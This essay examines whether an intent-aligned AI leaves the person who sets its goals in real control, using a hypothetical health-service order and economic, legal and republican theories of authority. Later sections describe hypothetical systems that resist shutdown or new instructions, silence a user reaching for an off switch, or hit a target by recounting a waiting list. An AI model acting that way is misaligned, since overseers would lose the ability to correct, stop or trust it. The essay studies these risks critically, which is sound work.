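# Whether intent-aligned AI leaves the goal-setting human in effective control

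## Intent alignment and the question of control

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or body whose goals the system exists to serve, such as a user with a chatbot or a government with an automated ministry. AI researchers mostly discuss intent alignment as a safety property, since a system that is trying to help seems less likely to act against the people it serves. Intent alignment also raises the question of whether the principal has effective control, meaning the ability to determine what happens in practice. The principal has the right to decide, but the system carries out every order according to its own estimate of what the principal wants.

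### What the terms mean

The word "alignment" is too loose for this question. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals that go by that name: that an AI reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not steer the world towards bad ends of its own or, at the extreme, take over. They argue that work on one ideal can set back another. For example, reducing how often a model makes things up makes it more reliable but also more competent, which is unwelcome to anyone who fears that it has hidden aims.

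Intent alignment is narrower than any of these. Its standard definition comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who in 2018 called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the system's motives and leaves out its knowledge and skill. Christiano's illustration is an assistant that goes out and buys apples because it thinks its principal likes apples, when in fact the principal prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned. In the philosophers' term, his definition holds *de dicto*: the assistant is aiming at "whatever my principal wants", under that description, and has a false belief about what fits it. On the rival *de re* reading, an aligned assistant would have to aim at the particular thing the principal does want, here oranges. Learning about the oranges would make the assistant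 better at its job and no more aligned than before. (The reliability ideal that Jha and colleagues describe gives the opposite verdict on the apples, because it counts any shortfall from fully competent output as misalignment.)

Christiano admitted that his definition was very imprecise, and thought "what the operator wants" was harder to pin down than "trying". Even so, the definition distinguishes between an assistant trying to do what its principal wants and the principal getting it, since a perfectly aligned assistant can still buy the wrong fruit.

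Unlike an intent-aligned AI, a value-aligned AI pursues good values whether or not anyone instructs it. It might ignore an order it judged harmful, so nobody would expect the person giving orders to control it. An intent-aligned AI takes its instructions from a particular human. Supporters and critics of intent alignment both tend to assume that this human is in charge, which reassures the supporters and alarms the critics.

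### The waiting-times order

Suppose a president tells the AI that runs her country's health service to cut hospital waiting times by a third within a year. The system finds three ways to do it. It could move money out of the roads budget to hire more surgeons and nurses. It could drop low-priority operations, which would free theatres and staff for other patients. Or it could change who counts as waiting, so that the official figure falls while patients wait as long as before.

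Record-keeping can move such a figure a long way, even without any evidence of foul play, as it did in England. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, looked at the National Health Service's waiting list for planned hospital care, which had levelled off and then begun to shrink. Hospitals were still finishing fewer cases than they took on, with 86 completed for every 100 new referrals in May 2025. The list shrank anyway because, over the two years to March 2025, an average of about 245,000 cases a month left it without any hospital reporting them as complete. Many of these removals were probably proper. Staff remove duplicates and patients whose treatment nobody had recorded, and a referral can also come off the list after a missed first appointment. The public data do not show how many removals were of this kind.

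The practice has continued on much the same scale. Health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament in a written answer, *NHS: Waiting Lists* (2026), that 21.8 million cases left the list in 2025/26, including 3.18 million unreported removals. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, wrote in 2026 that the published figures still do not clearly separate patients whom hospitals treated from those they removed without treatment.

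The president's AI infers correctly that she meant shorter waits for actual patients, so it rejects the recount. A system that followed only the letter of her order might have accepted it, and researchers have proposed many ways of inferring intent to prevent that failure. But the roads plan and the operations plan remain, and either would shorten real waits by a third. The president mentioned neither, and both fit the evident purpose of her order. The system therefore has discretion over which plan to choose, and its choice decides whether drivers put up with worse roads or some patients go without an operation they had been expecting.

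The president's intention on the day she gave the order matters here. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, and recommends judging alignment against a target fixed in advance. A president who sees good figures at the end of the year may well say, and believe, that she had wanted the roads plan all along. The example therefore assumes that when she gave the order, she wanted patients treated sooner and had no view about who should bear the cost.

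### From wish to action

Between the president's wish and the cancelled roadworks lies a chain of steps, and she acts only at the start of it.

| Step | Who acts | In the waiting-times case |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Principal | She wants patients treated sooner |
| Words and behaviour | Principal | She gives the order; her speeches and past budgets are further evidence |
| Model of intent | System | It estimates that she means real waits, and rejects the recount |
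| Plan | System | It picks the roads plan or the operations plan |
| Action | System | It moves the money or drops the operations |

The break between the second and third rows existed long before computers. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that people can know another person's will only through that person's words or acts, or "by conjecture taken from his scope and purpose". The AI's model of intent is a conjecture in this sense, though it may be an extremely good one.

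The break between the third and fourth rows is newer, at least for users of software. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* that with a traditional program, the user picks an operation and the machine performs it. With an AI, the user describes an outcome and the system determines which operations will produce it. Terry and colleagues identify three places where a designer can involve the user again: checking how the system has interpreted the request, inspecting or altering how it carries out the work, and verifying the result. In their example, a person asks for a to-do app, and the AI replies that it will write a basic one in JavaScript and HTML that can add and delete items. If the AI then waits for a yes, its reply is a checking step, a point at which the system reports its interpretation or plan and waits for the principal's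 approval.

Designers choose how many checking steps to include, and a system can be intent-aligned with very few. If there are none, the president gives her order and has no further part until she sees the results and decides whether to give another.

### Who is in control?

Control could plausibly lie with whoever originates the goal (the originator view) or with whoever decides what the goal requires (the interpreter view).

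The originator view starts from how people ordinarily talk about delegation. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) compares a self-driving car to a small child raking leaves on a parent's instructions. The child does most of the work, but the two are collaborating under the parent's authority because the parent set the goal, is watching, and would step in if the raking went badly. Likewise, the passenger, not the car, chooses to go to the grocery store, and either the passenger or the manufacturer supervises the driving and can stop it. Nyholm says the same of military robots and their commanding officers. Applied to the health service, his account makes the president the senior partner, with the system acting in her service, because she set the goal and can halt the programme.

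Hobbes held an older version of this view. He says that an ambassador whose written instructions don't cover a situation should do what reason suggests will best serve his sovereign's interest, and he calls this fidelity. He also says that when a judge decides a case according to the reasons that moved the sovereign to make the law, the judgment is the sovereign's, not the judge's. By the same logic, if the AI moves the roads money for the president's reasons, the president has moved it.

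Nyholm, however, is mainly concerned with who should answer for harm, and he notes that people can bear responsibility without direct control, for instance because they own the machine or hold a certain office. It would be fair to blame the president for the potholes even if she never heard about the roads plan. That supports the claim that the act was done on her authority but leaves open whether she controlled it. His account also depends on the human's ability to supervise and intervene, which is easier to picture for a parent in a garden than for a president overseeing an entire health service.

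The interpreter view also has a long history, some of it in the same chapter of Hobbes. He insisted that only the sovereign may appoint interpreters of the law, because a crafty one could give it a meaning contrary to the sovereign's, and then "the interpreter becomes the legislator". Bishop Hoadly, quoted in Peter Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, went further and said that anyone with absolute authority to interpret the laws is "truly the Law Giver", whoever first wrote or spoke them. Hobbes feared dishonest interpreters, but Hoadly's claim also covers honest ones, which makes it the relevant one for an intent-aligned AI. Suber considers it indisputable that interpretation has a law-making effect, but adds that many would not go as far as Hoadly. Hoadly's claim is also limited to absolute authority, and the AI's authority to interpret the president is not formally absolute, because she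 can overrule it. Whether it is close to absolute in practice depends on how often she would notice an interpretation that she had reason to overrule.

Much about modern AI agents supports the interpreter view. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability for such agents, describes a system that interprets each request using all its training and background instructions, divides the main goal into subgoals, and may hand these to other agents that make their own plans. The human "always has nominal control", but the agent's goals are "not a copy of the user's goals or plans". Discretion enters even earlier, during training. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) find in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that the people who rate a model's answers have wide latitude in deciding what alignment will mean.

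### Why setting a goal can fall short of determining the outcome

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a goal as a single outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and a goal as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. A goal is nearly always a set. Let *G* be the set of all futures that would satisfy the president's order as she meant it. The recount leads to a future outside *G*. The roads plan leads to a future *r* and the operations plan to a future *o*, both inside *G*. Because her order fixes only *G*, something else has to choose between *r* and *o*, and in this case the AI does.

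The system can make the choice itself without deceiving anyone. Even if it published its reasoning in full, the choice would still have been its own unless someone read the reasoning and objected in time. The system also need not be mistaken. In the apples case, the assistant has missed a fact, and knowing its principal better would correct the error. The health system, by contrast, could know everything about the president's wishes on the day of the order and still find no preference between *r* and *o*, because she had not formed one.

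A defender of the originator view can reply that she has therefore lost nothing. She asked for shorter waits and got them, and by Chin and colleagues' definition she was in control of that goal. This seems right about the goal she set, but having no view about something is different from being indifferent to it. A president who has never thought about the roads budget may discover that she cares about it a great deal only after the money has been spent.

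It helps to ask, as Chin and colleagues recommend, at what level somebody is in control. In their example, a delivery company sets its drivers' routes and each driver decides how to drive them. Both are in control of different things, and nobody thinks the company has lost control because a driver changed lanes. Similarly, the president controls whether waits fall and the AI controls how. A sceptic might say this doesn't settle the dispute, and would have a point. The company leaves only small decisions to its drivers, whereas the president has left her AI to decide whether a roads budget or a class of patients loses out, and for those patients that decision is itself the outcome.

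*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the principal-agent framework from economics to trace misalignment to either a badly specified objective or a difference in information between the agent and the principal. The recount exploits a badly specified objective, and a system that follows the intent behind an instruction rather than its wording can avoid it. But the president would still lack the AI's information about each plan's downsides and who would bear them, however sincerely it tried to serve her.

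*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a standard method of hazard analysis to AI, describes a sharper case. In one of its scenarios, the AI understands the intended objectives better than its human controller does, and it declines an instruction because carrying it out would put the process it manages into a hazardous state. The president's AI has never refused her an instruction, which makes her position harder to notice.

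The president could tell the AI to ask her before making any important choice. She would then decide about the roads, but the AI would still have to judge which choices were important. Christiano's aligned assistant makes a similar judgment when it decides whether to ask about the fruit, based on how much it thinks the answer matters to its principal, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. An AI that brings the president the roads plan for approval may already have decided, without asking, which hospitals get the new surgeons first and which operations count as low priority.

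## What it takes to control an outcome through someone else

Acting on a single order, the president's AI has taken money from the roads or cancelled a class of operations. Whether she still controls the health service depends on what it takes to control something through someone else. There are several tests for this, and the same servant can pass one and fail another. The simplest is whether she reliably gets what she wants. Economists who study organisations look instead at whose knowledge each decision is based on. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons ask whether the machine responds to human reasons, and whether some person understands it well enough to answer for it. Political theorists in the republican tradition (which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party) ask whether anyone has unchecked power over her.

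### Getting what one wants

The president passes the outcome test if she wanted shorter waits and waits got shorter. Passing the test isn't enough to show control, because a person who wants the sun to rise would pass it too. Chin and colleagues' definition of control already excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, as well as those that happened by luck.

Even this careful version of the outcome test measures only results. An heir's trustees might never consult her but always invest her money exactly as she would wish. Her wishes explain what they do, yet many people would hesitate to say that she controls the fortune. A defender of the outcome test can ask what she is missing, since people usually want control over something in order to get what they want from it. That is a fair challenge, and the other tests lead to different answers.

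### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it in practice. Aghion and Tirole also remark that a country's president controls only a few of the decisions her executive branch makes.

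"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that a subordinate can gain real authority, or effective control over decisions, by being better informed than his principal. She keeps the formal authority to reverse his decisions. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, overruling him would probably make things worse, so she approves whatever he proposes.

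In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first, and some would be bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing, and the agent does the same with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. His choice is worth α*B* to her on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his preferences agree with hers. If neither is informed, nothing happens. After subtracting *g*(*E*), the cost of finding out, her expected payoff is

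*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

and the agent settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

She does best by investigating until a little more certainty costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left-hand side shrinks as α*e* grows, because she gains less from studying the projects if the agent will probably study them and choose well for her. For example, if *B* is 1 and the cost is *E*²/2, her best *E* is 1 − α*e*. If the agent is informed nine times out of ten (*e* = 0.9), this becomes 1 − 0.9α.

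| Agreement (α) | Principal decides (*E*) | Agent decides | Neither is informed | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 40.5% | 4.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 60.75% | 6.75% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.905 |

Her formal authority is the same in every row. As the agent's preferences come to match hers, she investigates fewer decisions, his share of the decisions doubles, and she ends up considerably better off. Her control therefore increases by the outcome test but decreases by the real-authority test, even though the agent has deceived nobody and she has not been lazy. When their preferences match perfectly, her investigating adds only 0.005 to the 0.9 she would get by approving everything unread.

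An AI that is both intent-aligned and good at its job has a high α. Good intentions alone are not enough, as Christiano's example of the assistant and the apples shows. By this model, better alignment should leave a sensible principal with less real authority.

The table simplifies the original model by holding the agent's effort, *e*, fixed. In the original, *e* varies according to the condition (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), where *g* is now his own cost of learning about the options and *b* is his private benefit from getting his favourite project. The more often she interferes, the less effort he puts into learning. If α rises, she investigates less, so he learns more, which gives her even less reason to investigate. Letting *e* vary would therefore make the agent's share grow faster than in the table. Holding it fixed suits an AI that studies the options just as thoroughly whether or not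 anybody will overrule it. The cost *E*²/2 also violates Aghion and Tirole's condition that the marginal cost of learning rises without limit as *E* approaches 1, but this doesn't matter here because her best *E* stays well below 1. The table also leaves out pay. In the basic model, the agent earns a fixed wage. In a variant with bonuses for profitable projects, a larger bonus increases his real authority because he works harder and she checks less.

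A more serious limitation affects the original model too, which assumes that the principal has a favourite project and only needs to find out which one it is. The president had no preference between the roads plan and the operations plan. Reading the files would give her the facts about both, but she would still have to decide which she preferred.

She also doesn't have to approve everything blindly. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal's authority becomes entirely ineffective in their set-up only because she would rather have any of the relevant projects than none. In their example with three projects, one would harm her. If the agent can produce evidence that she can verify, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful project. The president could rule out the recount in the same way, by withholding approval until the system proved that real waits would fall.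 She would still be approving the roads plan or the operations plan without knowing why the system preferred it.

Overload and urgency also reduce real authority. Suppose the president oversees ten departments like this one, and the cost of her attention depends on the total she gives to all of them. If she divides it evenly, her best *E* for each department is a tenth of what it was. The agents then settle about 85% of decisions when α is 0.5 and 89% when α is 1. At that scale she has lost most of her real authority whether or not the agents share her goals, and alignment mainly affects how well the decisions turn out. When a decision cannot wait, Aghion and Tirole's principal makes only a cursory check, or none if agreement is high enough.

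An aligned AI might give some of this authority back. In the model, a human subordinate may withhold information that would help his superior investigate, to avoid being overruled. A system that cares only about what she wants has no such motive and could make its work easy to check. Making it half as hard for her to find out, with α at 1, raises her *E* from 0.1 to 0.2 and cuts the agent's share from 81% to 72%. The gain is modest because a principal who trusts her agent has little reason to look, however easy it is.

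Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to language models and adds another party, the vendor. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. But the vendor has already trained the system towards certain values, and a customer's prompts can shift its recommendations only within limits. Park put 20 two-option business decisions to several models, including versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. So the vendor may have settled part of what the president leaves to her AI before she used it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats an AI's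 authority as a weight that an organisation keeps adjusting as it learns about the system, whereas Aghion and Tirole's contract fixes the right to decide in advance.

### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners in the debate over autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may just press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

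Tracking requires a system to respond to both people's relevant moral reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The idea comes partly from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which a person controls an action only if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons for acting otherwise. It also draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. A weapon that tracks its commander's reasons must detect whether there are children at the target and change its behaviour if her reasons change.

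A system can get good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a health system that tracked the official waiting list instead of actual waits could look successful for years, as long as the two rose and fell together.

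Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for it. The condition fails if no one person understands both. For instance, programmers may know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

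An intent-aligned AI that knows its principal well should do well on tracking. If the president began to care about potholes, and the system could find out, its plan would change. (AI researchers call a related property non-obstruction. A system has it if the person would still get what they want from it after changing their mind.) Tracing requires a general grasp of the system and its effects, so the president could satisfy it while reading only one file in ten. Aghion and Tirole's test is harder for her to pass, because it depends on who settled each decision.

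Passing both conditions would not establish that the president is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the reasons a system tracks be human, but they do not specify whose. In their view, a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules that public authorities set, and possibly not a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. By the same reasoning, an AI that ran the health service according to its designers' or the legislature's reasons could be under meaningful human control even if the president had very little say. Tracking also gives no guidance when she has no reason to prefer one option, so the system could choose either the roads plan or the operations plan and still track her reasons.

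### The kindly master

For republicans, to be unfree is to have a master. The philosopher Philip Pettit explained in an interview with Persuasion that the Romans illustrated this with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. The slave can do what he likes, but only because his master lets him.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one agent dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes. She lacks freedom in that choice because she speaks with the employer's permission. Republican theorists traditionally call the employer's power "arbitrary", meaning that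 it is unchecked, whether or not it is used well. Kindness therefore cannot remove the domination, and a person can be dominated without knowing it.

The president's AI can interfere with her even though it is trying to do what she wants. Pettit counts agenda-setting as a way to remove an option, and an AI that shows her only the roads plan has removed the operations plan. This is true even though she had no preference between the two. Pettit treats two ways of doing something as a single option if nothing that distinguishes them matters to the chooser or would conventionally count as mattering, as when someone could write to a newspaper by letter or by email. The difference between worse roads and cancelled operations plainly matters by convention, so the plans are separate options, whether or not she has thought about them.

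The president has only a limited complaint on these grounds. Pettit considers domination most serious when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking freely, moving house or managing one's own affairs. Allocating a roads budget is not such a liberty, so an official who loses her say over it has a less serious complaint than the worker whose employer could silence her.

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue against hoping for a friendly superintelligent AI. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out his argument in steps. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. Anything with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity even if it never used it, so people would at best live as the pets of a kind owner, and we should not want one to exist.

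Sparrow also considers an AI that asks people what they want and helps them achieve it, which is close to intent alignment. He thinks this AI would still be a master. A government has to listen to its citizens, but they also need to be able to overthrow it if it fails to convince them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

Luck replies that the same argument would apply to God, who has at least as much power as any AI and whom nobody can remove. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should therefore hope that God does not exist, and people who would welcome a good God must reject at least one premise. This reply shows what Sparrow's supporters are committed to, but not which premise is false, and a thoroughgoing republican might accept the conclusion about God as well. The cases also differ in that Luck's God is good by definition, whereas an AI would be friendly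 only because engineers had made it so and nothing had since changed it.

The argument depends specifically on Pettit's idea of domination. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who criticises Pettit, thinks the real evil is subordination, in which one person ranks below another. As Pettit reports his view, only natural persons can stand in that relation, and the stronger party can end it by declining to use or endorse their power. On that account, an AI could not subordinate anyone, however powerful it was.

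### A servant who can be dismissed

The natural reply to Sparrow is that the president's AI is a servant she can dismiss, and so does not dominate her. Sparrow's own standard supports this reply, because if the power to overthrow a government is the ultimate check on it, a president who can switch off her AI has a similar check that is much easier to use. Pettit does not demand complete protection either. He allows that social norms or the prospect of ostracism can be enough to restrain the powerful, and that trivial interference may need no safeguard.

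The strength of this reply depends on how much the principal would lose by dismissing the agent. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the agent starts projects without approval and the principal can stop them later, but only at some loss to herself. She stops a project only when letting it continue would be worse for her. They compare this to impeachment, which takes back power through a difficult procedure. If hospitals could no longer schedule operations without the AI, switching it off would be so damaging to the president that she would put up with many decisions she disliked.

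She also has to know when to use the power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited role in government, and treats the ability to correct it and freedom from domination as separate requirements. Rost argues that overriding such a system must not require more capability than the people overriding it have, and that people can contest an interference only if they can tell that it is arbitrary. When the gap in ability is extreme, safeguards that normally work independently start to fail together, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. The president's case is much less extreme, but at an *E* of 0.1 she would be well informed about only one decision in ten, and she would use that same knowledge to judge whether to dismiss the system.

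Finally, the power to dismiss must not depend on the servant's goodwill. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction, change and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. If the off switch works only because of that disposition, the president is like the worker with the indulgent employer, because she stays in charge only as long as the system lets her. Rost therefore requires a technical guarantee that people can shut the system down, not just a legal right to do so.

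One could argue that an AI that could never want to resist has no power to resist. Sparrow doubts that such an AI would count as an agent, but Luck points out that most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. If Luck is right, a sufficiently fixed disposition might remove the domination as effectively as an external check would, though it would be difficult to know that the disposition was fixed.

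Dismissal may also leave the president dependent on somebody else. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) identifies whoever set an AI's built-in norms as the primary coercer when those norms coerce its users. A president who can switch her AI off but cannot retrain it may have much more to fear from its vendor than from the AI.

### Three servants

Suppose the president could choose among three servants. The literal servant follows her orders to the letter, even when she meant something else. The predictor always does what she would wish, but it takes no orders and nobody can force it to stop. The interpreter works out what she means, acts on that and accepts correction. She can switch it off even if it doesn't cooperate.

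| Test | Literal servant | Predictor | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes match her wishes | Fails when her words miss her meaning | Passes | Mostly passes, but it can misread her |
| Formal and real authority | Passes where she spells out the means | Fails on both | She has formal authority, but real authority only over what she looks into |
| Tracking | Fails, since it follows her words and not her reasons | Passes | Passes, apart from misreadings |
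| Tracing | Passes easily | Depends on whether anyone understands it and will answer for it | Passes if she or its designers understand it |
| Freedom from domination | Passes | Fails | Passes if she can tell when to step in and can afford to |

The president has plenty of authority over the literal servant but may get poor results. It might carry out the waiting-times order by recounting the list. She can prevent that by specifying every step, but then she has to find out everything for herself. In the worked model, this is like setting *e* close to 0, which pushes her best *E* close to 1.

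The tests conflict most sharply over the predictor, which gives her everything she wants and would even leave if she wished it gone, but still fails the domination test. It passes the tracking test because that test changes her reasons while holding the servant fixed, and the predictor adapts to any change in her. The domination test instead changes the servant's will while holding her wishes fixed, and she has no protection against that change.

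With the interpreter, getting the outcomes she wants conflicts with having real authority, which depends on which decisions she actually settles. The conflict gets worse as the interpreter improves, because the better it understands her, the less reason she has to check its work and the more decisions it settles. She can still be free from domination, because that depends on the power she holds, even if she seldom uses it.

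Suppose she has no view about roads on the day the interpreter chooses the roads plan. She gets the shorter waits she asked for, and the system hasn't ignored any of her reasons. It hasn't dominated her either, because she could have stopped it. Only the authority test takes into account that the interpreter made the choice.

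## Proposals for AI that does what its principal means

Since the 1960s, programmers have written software designed to do what users mean, even when they make typing errors. Later proposals for AI extend the idea to instructions in ordinary language. They differ in how much the system infers and how much it leaves the person to decide.

### Lisp's "Do What I Mean"

The computer scientist Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", in 1968, according to Xerox's 1983 *Interlisp Reference Manual*. DWIM corrected errors in programs written in Lisp, a language that many early AI researchers used. When a program used a name that Lisp did not recognise, DWIM guessed what the programmer had intended, corrected the name and continued running the program.

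The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter describes a programmer who makes mistakes while defining a factorial function. He misspells two function names and forgets to press Shift, typing a 9 and a 0 instead of parentheses. When he asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM corrects all five errors it encounters and prints the answer, 6. It also fixes the definition so the errors won't recur. To correct a misspelled function name, DWIM searches a list of functions the user often calls, which amounts to a very simple model of intent.

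DWIM had a checking step that users could relax. In "trusting" mode, it made most corrections by itself and printed a message about each one. In "cautious" mode, the initial setting, it showed the user each correction and waited a limited time for a yes or no. If the user did nothing, DWIM took the default answer, which for spelling corrections was normally yes. A user who wanted more time could press the space bar, and DWIM would then wait indefinitely. When the manual repeats the factorial example in cautious mode, the user answers three of the five questions, and DWIM takes the default for the other two when time runs out.

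The manual treated wrong guesses as a minor problem. The error would have stopped the program anyway, so the user had to step in whether or not DWIM tried to help, and an UNDO command reversed the change. The exception, which had not yet been seen in practice, was a wrong correction that started a destructive computation and lost information before anyone could interrupt it.

None of this reassurance applies to the president's health service. DWIM dealt with errors that another Lisp programmer could have fixed without knowing what the program was for. The programmer who made the error had one command in mind, and the mistake was easy to notice because the program stopped. The president's order contains no typing errors, but her AI has to work out the order's purpose. If it gets the purpose wrong, no error message will appear, and nobody can undo a year of cancelled operations.

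### Wishes granted to the letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, explained in 2007 why a powerful machine that obeys only the literal wording of an instruction would be dangerous. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that repeatedly resets time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and he cannot run in to save her, so he sets the pump to favour futures in which she ends up far from the centre of the building. His specification is met when the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

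If the wish also says that she must be alive, the pump might still deliver her with terrible injuries. Let *G* again be the set of futures that would satisfy the person, and let *L* be the set of futures that fit the words of the wish. A literal machine may choose anything in *L*, so the wish is safe only if all of *L* lies inside *G*. Each extra condition makes *L* smaller, but the person can add only the conditions they have thought of. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless the machine judges outcomes by the person's own values, which he thought were far too complicated to write into a wish.

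The pump also has an emergency button for owners who regret their wishes. Its makers have set it to avoid futures in which anyone presses the button, hoping this will keep it from upsetting people. In the story, a burning beam falls on the owner just as he reaches for the button. A machine designed to avoid complaints can do so equally well by pleasing its user or by silencing him.

Modern language models have made part of this problem much easier. Nobody needs to explain to them that rescuing a person means rescuing her alive. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2024 that existing models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. But Yudkowsky's worry still applies to a capable system that understands what its principal meant and pursues something else.

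### Do what I mean and check

Herd proposed in 2024 that developers should make following instructions the central goal of the first AIs with general, human-level abilities. The form he favours is "do what I mean and check". With the waiting-times order, it would work roughly like this:

1. The system infers what the president means, using her words and whatever it knows about how she talks. It rules out the recount.
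2. It predicts what would happen if it carried out the order in each of the available ways, including the side effects.
3. It reports what it has understood and what it plans to do.
4. It waits for her to approve the plan or change it.
5. It acts, and goes on accepting new instructions while it works.

Herd models this kind of AI on a good employee. When first asked to prepare a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports he will prepare, where he'll get the information and when he expects to finish. When asked to raise sales of one product, he doesn't do it by taking customers from another of the company's products. Even if he is quite sure that his boss deep down wants a holiday, he won't clear her calendar for a month without asking, because she would probably dislike someone else making that decision. If she tells him to set up a European division, he consults her before making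 elaborate commitments, even if he is confident that they would work.

This is narrower than many forms of intent alignment. The system learns what its principal tends to mean by what she says and aims to do it, rather than trying to learn what she wants in general. Herd doesn't even want it to aim at being helpful, because it would then have to decide for itself what counts as help. A principal who wants it to be helpful in certain ways can say so in standing instructions.

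The holiday and European division examples matter more for the president's control than the reports example. An employee who is unsure what his boss meant has an obvious reason to ask. The president's AI has no such doubt, so it would need another reason to consult her about the roads and the operations. The employee setting up the European division has such a reason, because each plan would have different side effects and leave the boss with different options later. A system that followed his example would show the president both plans, and she would have to form a view about who should bear the cost.

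The president would then control more than she did in the original case, though it would take her more time. Herd has also written about checking the likely results of major requests, but this again leaves the system to judge which requests are major. The president would also depend on the system's forecasts to choose between the roads and the operations. Experiments could test how carefully people read such reports before approving them.

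Herd thinks the approach suits a world where AI takes months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People would then have time to question the system, notice bad answers and retrain it. If the change came much faster, he thinks the approach might be too risky to use.

### Making room for the next instruction

In 2025 Herd described a series of problems with his own proposal. One threatens the proposal's appeal, which is that a system that does what it's told should also stop when it's told. Developers mostly train models to carry out the latest instruction. A capable system whose main goal is to fetch somebody's coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a different goal, because then the coffee would never arrive. Likewise, the president's AI might resist an order to reinstate the cancelled operations, because obeying would make it miss its target.

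Herd's best fix was to make following whatever instruction comes next the system's top priority, with the current task second. But a system can't follow instructions once it has been switched off, so this one would have a reason to avoid shutdown. He therefore added a higher priority, so that the system would first shut down if its principal told it to, second stay open to her future instructions, and third carry out the current task. He also suggested that it might shut itself down if the principal went missing, or if it estimated that the chance she would want it off was above a certain level.

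A system could satisfy "shut down if she says so" by preventing her from ever saying so, much as the Outcome Pump dealt with its regret button. The second priority, staying open to her instructions, rules this out, provided the system counts a shutdown order as one of them. The system would also have to leave her free to give whatever orders she liked, and Herd mentions that the instructions might need to forbid it from coercing her.

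Under a strict ranking, nothing lower on the list can ever outweigh the first priority, so the system should neglect the hospitals completely whenever that makes it even slightly less likely to miss a shutdown order. Developers would need to set a threshold below which it ignores such risks. They would also have to choose how confident it must be that she wants it off before it switches itself off, which determines how often it acts on a guess about her wishes without an order from her. Herd admits that the ranking feels clumsy but points out that current models can already handle several goals of different importance. Researchers have also tried to define corrigibility formally, without such a list.

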